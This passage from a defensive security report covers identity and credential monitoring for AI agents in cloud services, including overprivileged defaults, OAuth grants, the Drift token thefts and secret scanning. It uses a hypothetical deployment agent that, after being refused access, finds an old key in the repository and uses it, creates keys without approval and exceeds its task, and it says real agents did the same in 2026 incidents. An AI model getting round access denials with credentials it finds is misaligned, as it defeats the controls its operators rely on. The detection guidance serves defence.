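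To close this gap, AWS recommends letting developers create a role only if they attach a permissions boundary to it and put the role under a set path, and letting them pass only roles from that path. It also recommends a service control policy that reserves the security team's roles for principals with that team's tag. AWS warns against using tags on roles to control which ones a principal can pass, because the results are unreliable.

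### Agents that start with too much access

All these methods look for a change, but an agent whose role is too broad from the start doesn't need to make one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two such cases in 2026, one at Google and one at AWS.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* examines Vertex AI Agent Engine, Google's hosting service for agents. An agent deployed there ran under a service account that Google manages, with permissions Google had chosen. The researchers built an agent that revealed this account's credentials, then used them to read all the stored files in the customer's project. The credentials also gave them access to restricted software images in Google's own repositories.

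In the AWS case, Unit 42 found that a starter toolkit for setting up agents on AgentCore created a default execution role that covered the whole account instead of the single agent. One agent could read other agents' memories, download their software images and start them. It could also run code in any code interpreter. Since interpreters have their own roles, an agent with few permissions could use an interpreter's broader ones without editing a policy.

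Unit 42 demonstrated these problems itself and reports no attacks on customers, although a 31 March entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), could give the impression that one occurred. Palo Alto Networks sells products for finding overprivileged agents, but its main claims are still credible because the AgentCore permissions are visible in the default policies and both vendors responded to the findings.

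Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and advised customers to replace the default account with their own service account. It also told Unit 42 that other controls prevent the default account from altering the images Google uses in production. XM Cyber, another security company, reported a separate way for someone with few permissions to take over Google's managed accounts through Vertex AI. Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

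AWS received Unit 42's report in November 2025 and gave its clarifications in January 2026. It agreed that the toolkit's default roles do not follow least privilege, said they "should never be used in a production system", and added a warning to the documentation. Both vendors left customers to narrow the access themselves. That is a weak remedy for a tool meant to get an agent running quickly, since teams often keep the role their prototype started with.

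A rule could catch the AgentCore role when the toolkit creates it, because CloudTrail records the new role and its policies under the identity of the developer who ran the toolkit. Since the role is new, every permission in its policies counts as added, and a check against a reference policy could reject any that grant access to every agent's memory. A reachability search would need extra links for agents that can start other agents or use other agents' interpreters.

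On Google Cloud, the default account belongs to Google and a customer can't change its permissions, so a team has to check which identity an agent will use before deploying the agent. For agents that are already running, the team has to check the inventory, because no later event will show that their access was too broad from the start.

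## Short-lived tokens and OAuth grants

An agent needs a credential to use any identity a company gives it. The company can avoid storing a key by having the agent exchange a signed proof of identity for a token that expires within hours. Outside applications more often get access through OAuth, where a user approves a request once and the application can renew its tokens without asking again. In both cases, a security team has to know which records to search and how to cut off access before it expires.

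### How Claude signs in to an AWS role

Claude Tag, an Anthropic service in public beta, adds Claude to a company's Slack channels. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), connecting one person's accounts no longer suits the work because many people share Claude in a channel. Claude therefore has its own identity, and each channel has a separate agent.

Suppose the web shop connects its releases channel to an AWS role called claude-releases. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes the exchange that follows when someone in the channel asks Claude to do something in AWS:

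1. Claude sends a request from its sandbox. Agent Proxy, a program at the sandbox's network boundary, matches the destination to a connection that an administrator has set up for the channel.
2. Anthropic issues an identity token, a signed piece of text that names the company, the agent and the destination. It is valid for ten minutes.
3. AWS checks the signature, issuer, destination and expiry time, and compares the agent's name (the token's "subject") with the role's trust policy.
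4. If everything matches, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role, which last one hour.
5. Agent Proxy signs Claude's request with those credentials and forwards it. The model and the sandbox never receive them.

The subject needs the most care. Anthropic issues tokens for all Claude Tag customers under the same issuer name, and every token for AWS names the same destination. A valid signature therefore proves only that the token came from Anthropic, and the trust policy has to establish whose agent it belongs to. The strictest condition names one agent:

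```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "identity.anthropic.com/agents:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
    "identity.anthropic.com/agents:sub":
      "<the company's subject prefix>cagt_EXAMPLE1"
  }
}
```

Anthropic's *Connect an AWS role* also permits a looser condition that accepts any subject with the company's prefix. This condition admits agents from all of the company's channels, including any created later. Anthropic's settings still determine which channels can use the connection, but AWS no longer enforces that limit.

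Without a condition on the subject, the role would accept tokens from other companies' agents, so removing the condition is as serious as adding an unknown account to the trust policy. A rule that compares only the principals in the old and new policies would miss this change, because the principal is Anthropic's identity provider in both.

Many companies will probably start with the looser condition, because Anthropic's console doesn't show agent names. An administrator has to let the agent sign in once and copy its name from CloudTrail. Somebody then has to remember to tighten the policy, and to update it if the channel is deleted and recreated, because the new channel gets a new agent. Anthropic's console can check a trust policy that an administrator pastes in, but it doesn't review the policy on the role itself.

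The administrator also chooses which AWS addresses Claude can reach. The list initially covers every AWS service. If the shop narrows it to file storage, Claude can't send CreateAccessKey to IAM through this connection, even if the role allows the action. A blocked attempt never reaches AWS, so CloudTrail doesn't record it.

### What CloudTrail records at issue and at use

The exchange produces an AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity event. Shortened, and with invented values, it would look like this:

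```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "WebIdentityUser",
    "userName": "<the company's subject prefix>cagt_EXAMPLE1",
    "identityProvider": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:oidc-provider/
                         identity.anthropic.com/agents"
  },
  "eventTime": "2026-09-21T13:00:05Z",
  "eventName": "AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
  "awsRegion": "us-east-1",
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/claude-releases",
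    "roleSessionName": "session-7f3a"
  },
  "responseElements": {
    "credentials": {
      "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE7",
      "expiration": "Sep 21, 2026, 2:00:05 PM"
    }
  },
  "readOnly": true
}
```

This record names the agent, but the records of what Claude then does in AWS contain only the role's identity, which AWS calls "Role identity only (no user)". If a CreateAccessKey request signed with `ASIAEXAMPLE7` arrives at 13:41, an analyst has to match it to this record to learn which channel's agent sent it, as with deploy-agent's sessions.

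The session name identifies the Claude session that signed in, which can mislead an analyst. According to Anthropic, threads in a channel can share the credentials from one sign-in until the hour is nearly over. A key that Claude created in one thread could therefore appear under the session of another thread that signed in forty minutes earlier.

The log also can't show who asked for the key. Anthropic's *Identity token reference* states that the token carries no information about the person behind the request. CloudTrail can narrow the search to one channel and roughly one hour, but the team then has to read the messages there.

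A denied request is easier to interpret because its position in the log shows which control stopped the agent. `AccessDenied` on the sign-in means the trust policy rejected the token. If the sign-in succeeded and a later action was denied, the cause is the role's permissions or another policy. Once the connection is working, a rejected token is worth an alert because it may come from an agent that shouldn't have access to the role.

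On Google Cloud, Claude can exchange its token for one that acts as a service account. Google's default logs leave out that step.

### What an expiry time changes

A thief can use a copied token only until it expires. If theft is equally likely at any moment, the token has on average half its life left. The cost of a shorter life is more records. The table assumes 200 agents that run around the clock and replace each credential when it expires:

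| Credential | Average time left when stolen | New credentials per day |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token | 7.5 minutes | 19,200 |
| 1-hour token | 30 minutes | 4,800 |
| 12-hour token | 6 hours | 400 |
| Key replaced every 90 days | 45 days | About 2 |

Replacing 90-day keys with one-hour tokens cuts the average time a thief can use a stolen credential by a factor of 2,160. According to AWS, a role session lasts one hour by default, and a company can raise the maximum to 12 hours. Claude always gets a one-hour session, whatever the role's setting.

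Nobody can review 4,800 sign-ins a day, which would take 80 hours at one minute each. Even a filter that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would produce about five false alerts daily. Shorter token lifetimes add to the volume. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, which covers programs that sign in to Claude's API, allows token lifetimes as short as 60 seconds. At that lifetime, the same 200 agents would need 288,000 tokens a day.

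A team can still alert on unusual sign-ins by keeping a list of which subject normally uses which role and reporting only new pairs. If the shop adds Claude to five channels a week and each channel uses one role, this rule produces five alerts a week, and each alert should match a request from somebody who set up a channel.

The larger benefit for monitoring is that new long-lived keys become rare. A company that gives each of its 200 agents a key and replaces it every 90 days creates about 67 keys a month. If an agent creates one more without approval, an alert on every new key has a precision of about 1.5% (one real alert in 68). If the agents use tokens instead, and only two old programs still need a new key each month, the unapproved key accounts for one of three alerts.

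### What expiry does not prevent

A token's expiry doesn't stop an agent that is still running, because the agent gets another. If deploy-agent starts its session at 09:02 and begins exceeding its task at 09:17, it can still be exceeding it at 17:00 with its eighth one-hour token. An attacker who controls an agent through planted instructions doesn't need to steal its token. Keeping credentials out of Claude's sandbox prevents Claude from pasting them somewhere, but Agent Proxy will sign any request that the connection permits, regardless of who wrote the instruction that led to it.

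A thief with a copied token has a harder time renewing it. One way is to use the stolen session to assume the same role again, but since September 2022 AWS has allowed this only if the role's trust policy explicitly permits it, except for a very small number of older roles. AWS says roles rarely need to assume themselves, so an AssumeRole record in which the caller's role and the requested role are the same is a good trigger for an alert.

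A token's expiry also doesn't undo the changes made with it, so build-user's key outlives the session that created it. A key that Claude created through Agent Proxy would keep working too. AWS's reply would presumably carry the key's secret into Claude's sandbox, which would then hold the kind of lasting credential that Agent Proxy was meant to make unnecessary.

An agent with broad IAM permissions could also register a new identity provider with CreateOpenIDConnectProvider and create a role that trusts it. Whoever controls that provider can sign new identity tokens for as long as the role exists, and the account contains no extra key that would appear in an inventory. Companies register identity providers only occasionally, so each registration can trigger an alert.

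Short-lived tokens help less if an agent can switch to a stronger role. Classmethod's *Making AWS Operations by AI Safe* (2026) describes a set-up in which Claude Code runs under a read-only role, and the user restarts it under a stronger one to make changes. In the test, AWS blocked the read-only session from creating a storage bucket, and the session under the stronger role then created it. The two sessions were easy to tell apart because their names appeared in the AWS records.

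Classmethod says this control does not depend on the prompt. That is true of each role's permissions, but nothing enforces the restart. The read-only role is allowed to assume the stronger one, and the machine's configuration file already contains a profile for doing so. Claude Code could use its shell to run a single command under that profile without a restart. A company that uses this design should alert on every AssumeRole event for the stronger role and check that a person intended the switch. These events should be much rarer than ordinary sign-ins.

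### Ending a session before it expires

AWS can't recall a temporary credential, but it checks permissions on every request, so a new "deny" makes the credential useless. This is why AWS's pages seem to disagree about revocation: *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says the credentials remain valid until they expire and can't be revoked, while the IAM console has a button labelled "Revoke active sessions".

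The button adds a "deny" policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions to the role. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the policy blocks all actions by sessions that began before the revocation or up to about 30 seconds after it. This includes sessions of other agents and people using the role. Sessions that start later are unaffected.

Revocation alone may therefore block Claude for less than a minute. Anthropic says that after AWS denies a request, Claude signs in again on the next one. The "deny" doesn't cover a session that starts after the 30 seconds have passed.

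The team should therefore first block new sign-ins by changing the trust policy so it no longer accepts the agent, and then revoke the active sessions. It may have to revoke them again a few minutes later, because AWS policy changes can take that long to apply everywhere. An administrator can instead remove the connection in Anthropic's console, and Claude then stops using the role within about a minute. The credentials it already obtained stay valid in AWS for up to an hour, but only Agent Proxy holds them. Removing the connection is probably enough if the agent misunderstood its task. If the team suspects that somebody has copied the credentials, it also needs the "deny" in AWS.

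If several agents share a role, the team may want to stop only one session. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes policies that block a session by its name or by its source identity. The name can change when the session assumes another role, so the source identity is the better choice if the session has one.

Two kinds of access can survive these measures. If a team removes a role's permissions without adding an explicit "deny", a storage bucket's policy may still grant the role access. The revocation policy checks when a token was issued, so it doesn't affect long-lived keys. Revoking deploy-agent's sessions would leave build-user's new key working, so the team also has to search for anything the sessions created.

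### How an OAuth grant works

An outside supplier's agents usually get access through OAuth. The application sends a user to the provider's sign-in page with a list of scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar. After the user signs in and consents, the application receives an access token to attach to its requests, and often a refresh token that it can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

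The grant is the standing permission behind these tokens. Even if the employee who approved it forgets about it, the application can keep renewing its access until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. An administrator can often consent for the whole company at once, so a single approval can give an application access to every employee's mailbox.

AWS uses OAuth for its managed MCP server, but according to AWS's *Sign-In with OAuth 2.0*, the tokens only let an application reach the service. They don't add permissions or change how AWS checks permissions. If a developer approves a coding assistant, it can use whatever permissions the developer's role has. Limiting the assistant to read-only access requires a different role or a policy that applies to its requests.

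In AWS, the root user, the account's original login with full rights, needs no extra permissions to authorize an agent. A consent event from the root user should therefore go straight to an analyst.

Interactive access tokens for the MCP server last up to an hour. AWS replaces the refresh token every time the agent uses it, and the old one stops working. If a thief copies a refresh token and uses it first, the real application's next renewal should fail, which helps to reveal the theft. Applications also lose access for ordinary reasons, but a failed renewal is worth checking if nobody revoked the grant.

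### Events that record consent

Each provider records consent separately from the use of the tokens:

| System | New or wider grant | Renewal or use |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Sign-in | AuthorizeOAuth2Access | CreateOAuth2Token; later requests carry the sign-in session's identifier |
| Microsoft Entra | Consent to application; Add delegated permission grant; Add app role assignment to service principal | Sign-in logs |
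| Google Workspace | `authorize` in the OAuth log; `AUTHORIZE_API_CLIENT_ACCESS` in the admin log | `activity` in the OAuth log |

In Entra, a delegated permission lets an application act for a user who has signed in. An app role assignment can let the application act by itself, for example to read every mailbox in the company, so it usually deserves a higher severity. The Google admin event is similar because it records an administrator allowing a service account to act as any user within the listed scopes. Labels like these change occasionally, so a team should make a test grant before relying on a search.

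Entra's audit log records the consent but not the tokens issued under it, which is easy to miss. In the Microsoft forum thread *OAuth activity log in Azure AD* (AZ365, 2023), the user who started the thread found no record of token renewals in the audit log. A reply pointed to the sign-in logs, where the user at first saw only interactive logins. Sign-ins by programs are on separate tabs.

AWS's consent record contains the client's identifier and the address AWS sends the user back to. In AWS's sample, the identifier is a generated string and the address is on the user's own computer, so the record shows that a local program received access, but not which one. An application that runs on a supplier's website is easier to recognize because the address belongs to the supplier.

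AWS's sample also marks AuthorizeOAuth2Access as read-only, so a default EventBridge rule would skip it, even though this event records consent, which a team most wants to know about. A team that includes read-only events can use the `grant_type` field of CreateOAuth2Token to discard routine renewals.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, an intruder used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from hundreds of companies. The companies had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, to their Salesforce accounts, which held customer records and support tickets. Published reports describe an attack on the tokens that Drift held and don't attribute the breach to its language model.

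The intrusion began months earlier, according to a Salesloft statement reported by SecurityWeek. The intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and later entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens that customers had granted to Drift. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account.

The main primary account is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's security teams. According to the report, the thefts began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations. The Google report gives no total, so this figure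 is better read as a count of organizations exposed than of those that had data stolen.

Salesloft first indicated that only customers with a Salesforce connection were affected. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the intruder had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, eight days after the Salesforce tokens were revoked. A company that had checked only its Salesforce grant on 20 August would have missed the email grant.

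Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of the intrusion into its own Salesforce account. The intruder logged in with Drift's credential on 12 August and spent part of the next two days counting records and checking how many requests Salesforce would accept. On 17 August they exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of the problem on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it.

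For those eleven days, the activity came from an approved application with a valid credential, and no new grant or scope appeared. The signs of misuse were logins from rented servers at AWS and DigitalOcean, unfamiliar software names such as `Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0`, and a bulk export by a chat tool. Cloudflare now recommends restricting such connections to known network addresses and monitoring for large exports. It also admits that logs of traffic between two outside suppliers can be hard to collect.

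Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, says the intruder took refresh tokens, which can be exchanged for new access tokens until someone revokes them. It concludes that broad, persistent grants expose a company whenever a supplier holding them is compromised.

Cloudflare was still using Drift to let website visitors contact the company, but a reviewer could have asked whether a chat tool needed to read every support case. A narrower grant would have limited the theft. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen case text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them. According to Larsen and colleagues, the intruder searched the stolen data for AWS access keys and passwords, so an OAuth grant to a chat tool could have given the intruder access to a customer's cloud account.

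### Reviewing scopes

A fictional application called notes-agent summarizes meetings. An employee approved it in Entra a year ago. A review of its grant would have five steps.

1. **List the grants.** For each application, the team records the scopes, who consented, when, and whether the grant covers one user or the whole company. AWS grants have to be on the list too. The team can find them by searching for AuthorizeOAuth2Access, but event history covers only 90 days, so older consents require a trail.

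2. **Compare granted scopes with used ones.** For notes-agent, the result might be:

```
Granted = { read calendar, read mail, read all files, stay signed in }
Used    = { read calendar, stay signed in }
Unused  = { read mail, read all files }
```

"Stay signed in" is the scope that gives the application a refresh token. Working out which other scopes the application uses requires Microsoft Graph activity logs, which are off by default, so the team has to enable them well before the first review. Some legitimate scopes are used only once a year. A used scope also isn't necessarily justified, because a thief's requests count as use. In the Drift case, comparing granted scopes with used ones would have shown an application reading support cases, but not who was making the requests.

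3. **Find the owner.** Somebody has to explain what the application is for and what would break without it. The person who consented may have left the company. If no owner comes forward by a set date, the team can suspend the application before deleting anything, so that it can restore access quickly if a department complains.

4. **Narrow or revoke the grant.** Notes-agent needs the calendar, so the team removes access to mail and files. It then lists the grant again, because asking users to approve a shorter list doesn't necessarily cancel the old permissions. If the supplier's product only works with all four scopes, the company has to decide whether meeting summaries are worth that much access. For an AWS grant, narrowing means signing in under a role with fewer permissions.

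5. **Check that the refresh token no longer works.** A revoked grant can remain usable for a while. At AWS, revoking a refresh token immediately prevents new access tokens, but existing ones last up to an hour. If that is too long, AWS recommends a policy that denies requests from the affected sign-in session. After the longest access token has expired, the team searches the logs for any renewal or request under the old grant.

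An empty search result may only mean the application was idle. The supplier holds the refresh token, so the team normally can't check whether it still works. But the team can test the procedure on its own application by revoking the grant, attempting a renewal and confirming that the provider refuses it.

### What happens between reviews

A quarterly review is unlikely to coincide with an attack like the one on Drift. The known thefts lasted 11 days, so a quarterly review held on a random day would have had about a 12% chance of falling within that period, and a monthly review about 37%. A reviewer who did check during the thefts would have seen the same application with the same scopes as before.

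The clearest reasons to review an OAuth grant immediately are changes to the grant, such as new administrator consent, a wider scope or a new secret on the application. Changes in use should also prompt an immediate review, including the first request from an unfamiliar network, a sudden large export or activity after the application has been idle for months. When an employee leaves, someone has to take over the grants they approved.

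News from the supplier is another trigger, and it may arrive indirectly. Salesloft cut Drift's connections on 20 August and published a notice, but Cloudflare says it had no indication then that this concerned its own account, and it began its response three days later. If an integration stops working because the supplier has revoked its tokens, the customer should ask why on the same day. Doing so could have given Cloudflare three more days to find and replace the exposed tokens, although the theft was already complete.

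Replacing credentials frequently makes a company less dependent on noticing thefts. After the incident, Cloudflare disconnected every outside application from Salesforce, reconnected them with new secrets and began replacing those secrets weekly. A secret stolen at a random moment would then work for three and a half days on average. This is a lot of work for a company with many suppliers unless it automates the replacement. An intruder who remains inside the supplier's systems can also steal the new secret.

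### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

Ordinary OAuth tokens often make it hard to distinguish a user from the agent acting for them. RFC 8693, an OAuth standard for exchanging tokens, has an `act` field that names the party acting on the subject's behalf. Auth0, which sells login software, uses this field for agents. The user remains the subject, and `act` identifies the agent and the application that made the original request. Microsoft Entra's agent tokens also have separate fields for facts about the subject and the actor.

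A service that reads these fields can record that notes-agent opened a file for Maria. It can also block notes-agent without blocking Maria, or stop the agent from acting for her while still letting it act for other users.

Token and OAuth standards for agents are still incomplete. In August 2026, the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, published a draft on agents that act on their own behalf. The draft deliberately excludes agents that act for a user, and future documents are expected to combine the two cases.

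For Claude's access to AWS, adding an `act` field would not be enough. Anthropic says an AWS trust policy can check only the subject and destination of its token, and AWS's sample sign-in record has no field for an actor. But AWS does accept a source identity from an identity provider's token, records it at sign-in and keeps it for the session. Anthropic could in principle use this value to name the person who made the request. Claude would then need a separate sign-in for each person, because a session that several threads share can carry only one name.

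## Secrets sprawl and the inventory of non-human identities

Switching to short-lived tokens does not disable the keys a company already has. Suppose an engineer created build-user's first access key in March 2022 for a build program and pasted it into the program's configuration file. The company has since retired the program, but the key still works and the file is still in the company's code repository. In October 2026 the deployment agent is refused access, searches the repository, finds the key and uses it. Agents did the same with other people's credentials in some of the 2026 incidents.

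No rule that detects new credentials can catch this, because the CreateAccessKey event was legitimate and happened more than four years earlier. The October requests look like build-user's own.

Secrets sprawl is the spread of working credentials into code, configuration files, logs and chats, where nobody tracks them. The more of these credentials there are, the less an agent needs to create its own key.

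### How many secrets are exposed

The most detailed figures come from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company sells secret scanning, identity governance and decoy credentials, so it benefits if readers think the problem is large. It scans public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Some of its detectors match particular providers' key formats, while others use machine learning to detect passwords and other strings without a fixed format. Another model removes likely false positives.

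GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. The count depends heavily on the method. The company first reported 23.8 million for 2024, but lowered that to about 21 million after reprocessing its older data with an improved filter. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that the earlier edition of GitGuardian's report was a vendor's measurement, not a census, and that finding a secret doesn't show that it worked.

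Public commits grew by 43%, even faster than secrets. The number of secrets per thousand commits therefore fell, from about 15.7 in 2024 to 14.8 in 2025. The increase in secrets came from the larger volume of code.

For monitoring, how long exposed secrets keep working matters more. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. At that pace, the remaining number would take eight years or more to halve. The sample contains only secrets that the company can test automatically, so the share for other kinds may differ. The company says people leave old keys active because they fear breaking whatever depends on them. This is plausible because an old key may be in several programs that nobody has listed.

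Most of the secrets an agent can reach are not in public repositories. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded inside companies, 28% arose entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. Companies that use a secret scanner may not be typical, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between internal and public repositories.

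In late 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected credentials from the computers it infected. GitGuardian analysed the stolen credentials from 6,943 of these machines, more than half of which were build servers rather than laptops. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell settings, build outputs and tool caches. A coding assistant with shell access can usually read all of these locations.

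### Whether coding agents leak more secrets

GitGuardian also looked at commits with a "Co-Authored-By" line naming Claude Code. It reports a leak rate of 3.2% for these commits in 2025, compared with 1.5% for all public commits.

The difference doesn't show that Claude Code caused the extra leaks. From April 2025, its commits contained about twice as many lines as others. If secrets turn up in proportion to lines of code, a Claude Code commit of ordinary size would have had a rate of about 1.6%, close to the baseline. Claude Code's users may also have differed from other developers. GitGuardian says 54% of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year, and newcomers may both prefer coding agents and know less about handling keys. Projects built with agents may also connect to more outside services, each of which needs a credential.

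The label is also imperfect because it misses undeclared AI use, as noted in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), a study that counts such markers. The baseline therefore includes some agent-written commits, which would make any real effect look smaller.

The monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per thousand Claude Code commits in August and fall to 13 in December, about the same as for human-only commits. The yearly rate of 3.2% is higher than the rate in any month, so the yearly and monthly figures can't be based on the same count. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. But the rate had begun falling before then, and the number of Claude Code commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the users must have changed as well as the model.

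A study would have to compare the same developers doing similar work with and without the agent to isolate its effect. GitGuardian warns against attributing the gap simply to a failure of the tool, since a person decides what to publish. The figures are a good reason to scan large commits from coding agents before developers push them, but they are weak evidence that today's agents leak more than people do, especially since the data end in December 2025.

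The company also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them. Set-up guides encourage this by showing keys typed directly into the file. If the file instead names a credential profile, as in AWS's set-up, a leak of the file exposes no usable credential.

The total doesn't measure how common the mistake is. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a survey of 14,353 published MCP servers, found insecure secrets in 99 of them, or 0.69%. The two results don't conflict, because the survey examined the servers' own code, while most of the exposed keys are probably in the files of people who use the servers.

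### Patterns, entropy and validity checks

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. The simplest method is a pattern. An AWS access key identifier is easy to find because it begins with `AKIA` and has a fixed length. The secret half has no such prefix, so scanners also measure how random a string looks, using Shannon entropy:

```
H = − Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)     summed over each different character c

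"changeme" written four times      H = 2.75 bits per character
32 characters, all different       H = 5 bits per character
```

Here `p(c)` is the fraction of the string's characters that are `c`. A scanner that reports long strings above about 4 bits would ignore the placeholder and report the second string. It would also report many harmless identifiers and file hashes, which look just as random.

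Context helps scanners separate real credentials from placeholders and examples. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for agent software that applies more than 40 patterns, discards low-entropy placeholders and then lowers its confidence in matches from test or example files. In the paper's own benchmark, the scanner found 40 of 42 planted or known weaknesses, including exposed credentials, and raised six false alarms. One of the two weaknesses it missed was a credential in a Markdown document.

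That miss matters because agents often get their instructions from Markdown files. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that skills, which are packages of instructions and code for an agent, can also expose credentials in plain-language instructions or in script output that the model reads. Scanners built for source code don't cover these routes.

Scanners can also miss a key because of small details in the surrounding text. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) generated credentials from scanners' rules and placed them in different contexts. A scanner Mishra wrote detected nearly all of them in ten contexts but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed most credential types when certain characters followed them. The hyphen fault would matter less in practice, since it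 would affect about one in 64 credentials in one common token format. With only ten credential types, Mishra found no significant difference in overall detection between the three scanners tested.

Tests on real credentials have produced much worse results. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) ran several scanners on web applications containing 194 known credentials. One produced 1,402 false positives. Another, Titus, had a precision of 78.4% but found only 20.6% of the credentials, or about 40. *SecretSifter* (2026), which uses a closely related benchmark, acknowledges that the data came from a single organization and that its author built the tool under test. The scores may therefore differ at other companies, but a clean scan is poor evidence that a repository contains no secrets.

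A validity check reduces false positives by trying the credential. For an AWS key, the scanner can send a request that only looks up which identity the key belongs to. If AWS returns the identity, the key works. A failure is less informative, because the scanner may have found only half of the credential or may have no test for that provider. According to GitGuardian, 46% of critical secrets have no automatic check, so a team that fixes only confirmed secrets would leave these in place. A successful check also doesn't show what the key can do, and the company estimates that about 10% of working secrets pose little risk.

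Checking a key counts as using it, so a team should record when its scanner runs. Otherwise, a key that nobody has needed for years may look active.

### The audit in Caging the Agents

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports the results of a security scan at a healthcare technology company. The company ran nine agents using the open-source agent framework OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine in Google Cloud. On 11 March 2026, a separate audit agent called Tony logged in to all nine machines. It searched shell settings, command history, OpenClaw's configuration and the agents' working folders for exposed credentials, and checked who could read the files. It also compared security settings between machines and checked that each agent had the current rules against prompt injection.

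| Finding | Machine | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 credentials in shell settings | Galadriel | High | Fixed the same day |
| Configuration file readable by every account on the machine | Galadriel | High | Fixed the same day |
| Configuration file readable by every account on the machine | Boromir | High | Fixed the same day |
| AWS Bedrock key in shell settings | Gandalf | High | Fixed the same day |
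| Three findings of scattered settings files | Gandalf | Medium | Left open |
| Settings file containing tokens | Boromir | Medium | Left open |

The other six machines had no findings above low severity. The twelve credentials on Galadriel included a GitHub token and credentials for AWS Bedrock, so an agent running in Google Cloud could also access AWS. A team that monitored only Google's logs would have missed any use of the AWS credentials.

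To fix the problems, Tony deleted the credentials from the shell settings, saved backups of the files and restricted the configuration files to their owner. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys. If nobody replaced them, any copy made before 11 March would still work, and the backups might contain the keys too. Restricting a file to its owner doesn't keep the agent out if the agent runs under the owner's account.

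The company plans to fix this with a credential proxy much like Anthropic's Agent Proxy. The audit doesn't test the proxy because the fleet was still moving to that design. Maiti is an executive at a healthcare company and runs a security firm, and no outsider checked the results. The findings are still believable because they are ordinary mistakes that don't make the company look good.

Tony is itself a risk because it can log in to every machine. Maiti notes that Google's Admin Activity logs record Tony's actions and that Tony can't alter them. But those logs cover changes to cloud resources, and normally wouldn't show which files Tony opened after logging in to a machine. Using a scanner that isn't an agent would reduce the risk, as would using separate identities for finding secrets and fixing them. The paper suggests both.

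### Building the inventory

A scanner finds copies of credentials, while an inventory starts from the providers' own lists of identities and credentials and so includes keys that no scanner has found. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports keeping an inventory because a service account created for a project and then forgotten is a permanent, unmonitored path to data.

The first step is to list the identities. In AWS these are users and roles, with their keys, passwords and trust policies. Google Cloud has service accounts and their keys, and Entra has application registrations, agent blueprints and their secrets. Third-party applications with OAuth grants belong on the list too. Each cloud account needs its own query, and the one most likely to be missed is an old test account.

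The team then adds the information that the providers don't have. The registry proposed in *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists each identity's owner, business purpose, creation date, granted access, connected systems and next review date. For agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes also recording who operates the agent, who authorized it, which tools it has and how long its authority lasts. The owner should be a team with a named contact, since a single person may leave.

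Suppose the web shop draws up its inventory on 5 October 2026. Its trail has run since January 2024. Four of the entries might be:

| Credential or identity | Owner and purpose | Created | Last used | Expiry or review | Creation record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| build-user, first key | None found | March 2022 | 4 October | None | None; older than the trail |
| build-user, `AKIAEXAMPLE2` | None found | 14 September 2026 | 21 September | None | Found; created by deploy-agent without a ticket |
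| report-user, `AKIAEXAMPLE8` | Finance; monthly sales report | 3 June 2026 | 1 October | Review in December | Missing |
| claude-releases role | Release team; Claude's work in AWS | September 2026 | 5 October | One-hour sessions | Found; matches a ticket |

The first entry would expose the agent's use of the old key. The build program no longer exists, so nothing should have used its key on 4 October. The date doesn't show what used the key, but the team can search CloudTrail for the key's identifier to see where the requests came from. If the build program still ran every day, the last-use date would look normal and the agent's requests would be much harder to spot.

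Scanning results and the inventory are more useful together. When a scanner finds an AWS key in a file, the team can use the key's identifier to look up the user, the user's permissions and the owner, who can say what would break if the key were replaced. If a key has no owner, the team can deactivate it before deleting it, as with an OAuth application. Deleting only the exposed file does little, because the key still works for anyone who has a copy.

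### When an entry has no creation record

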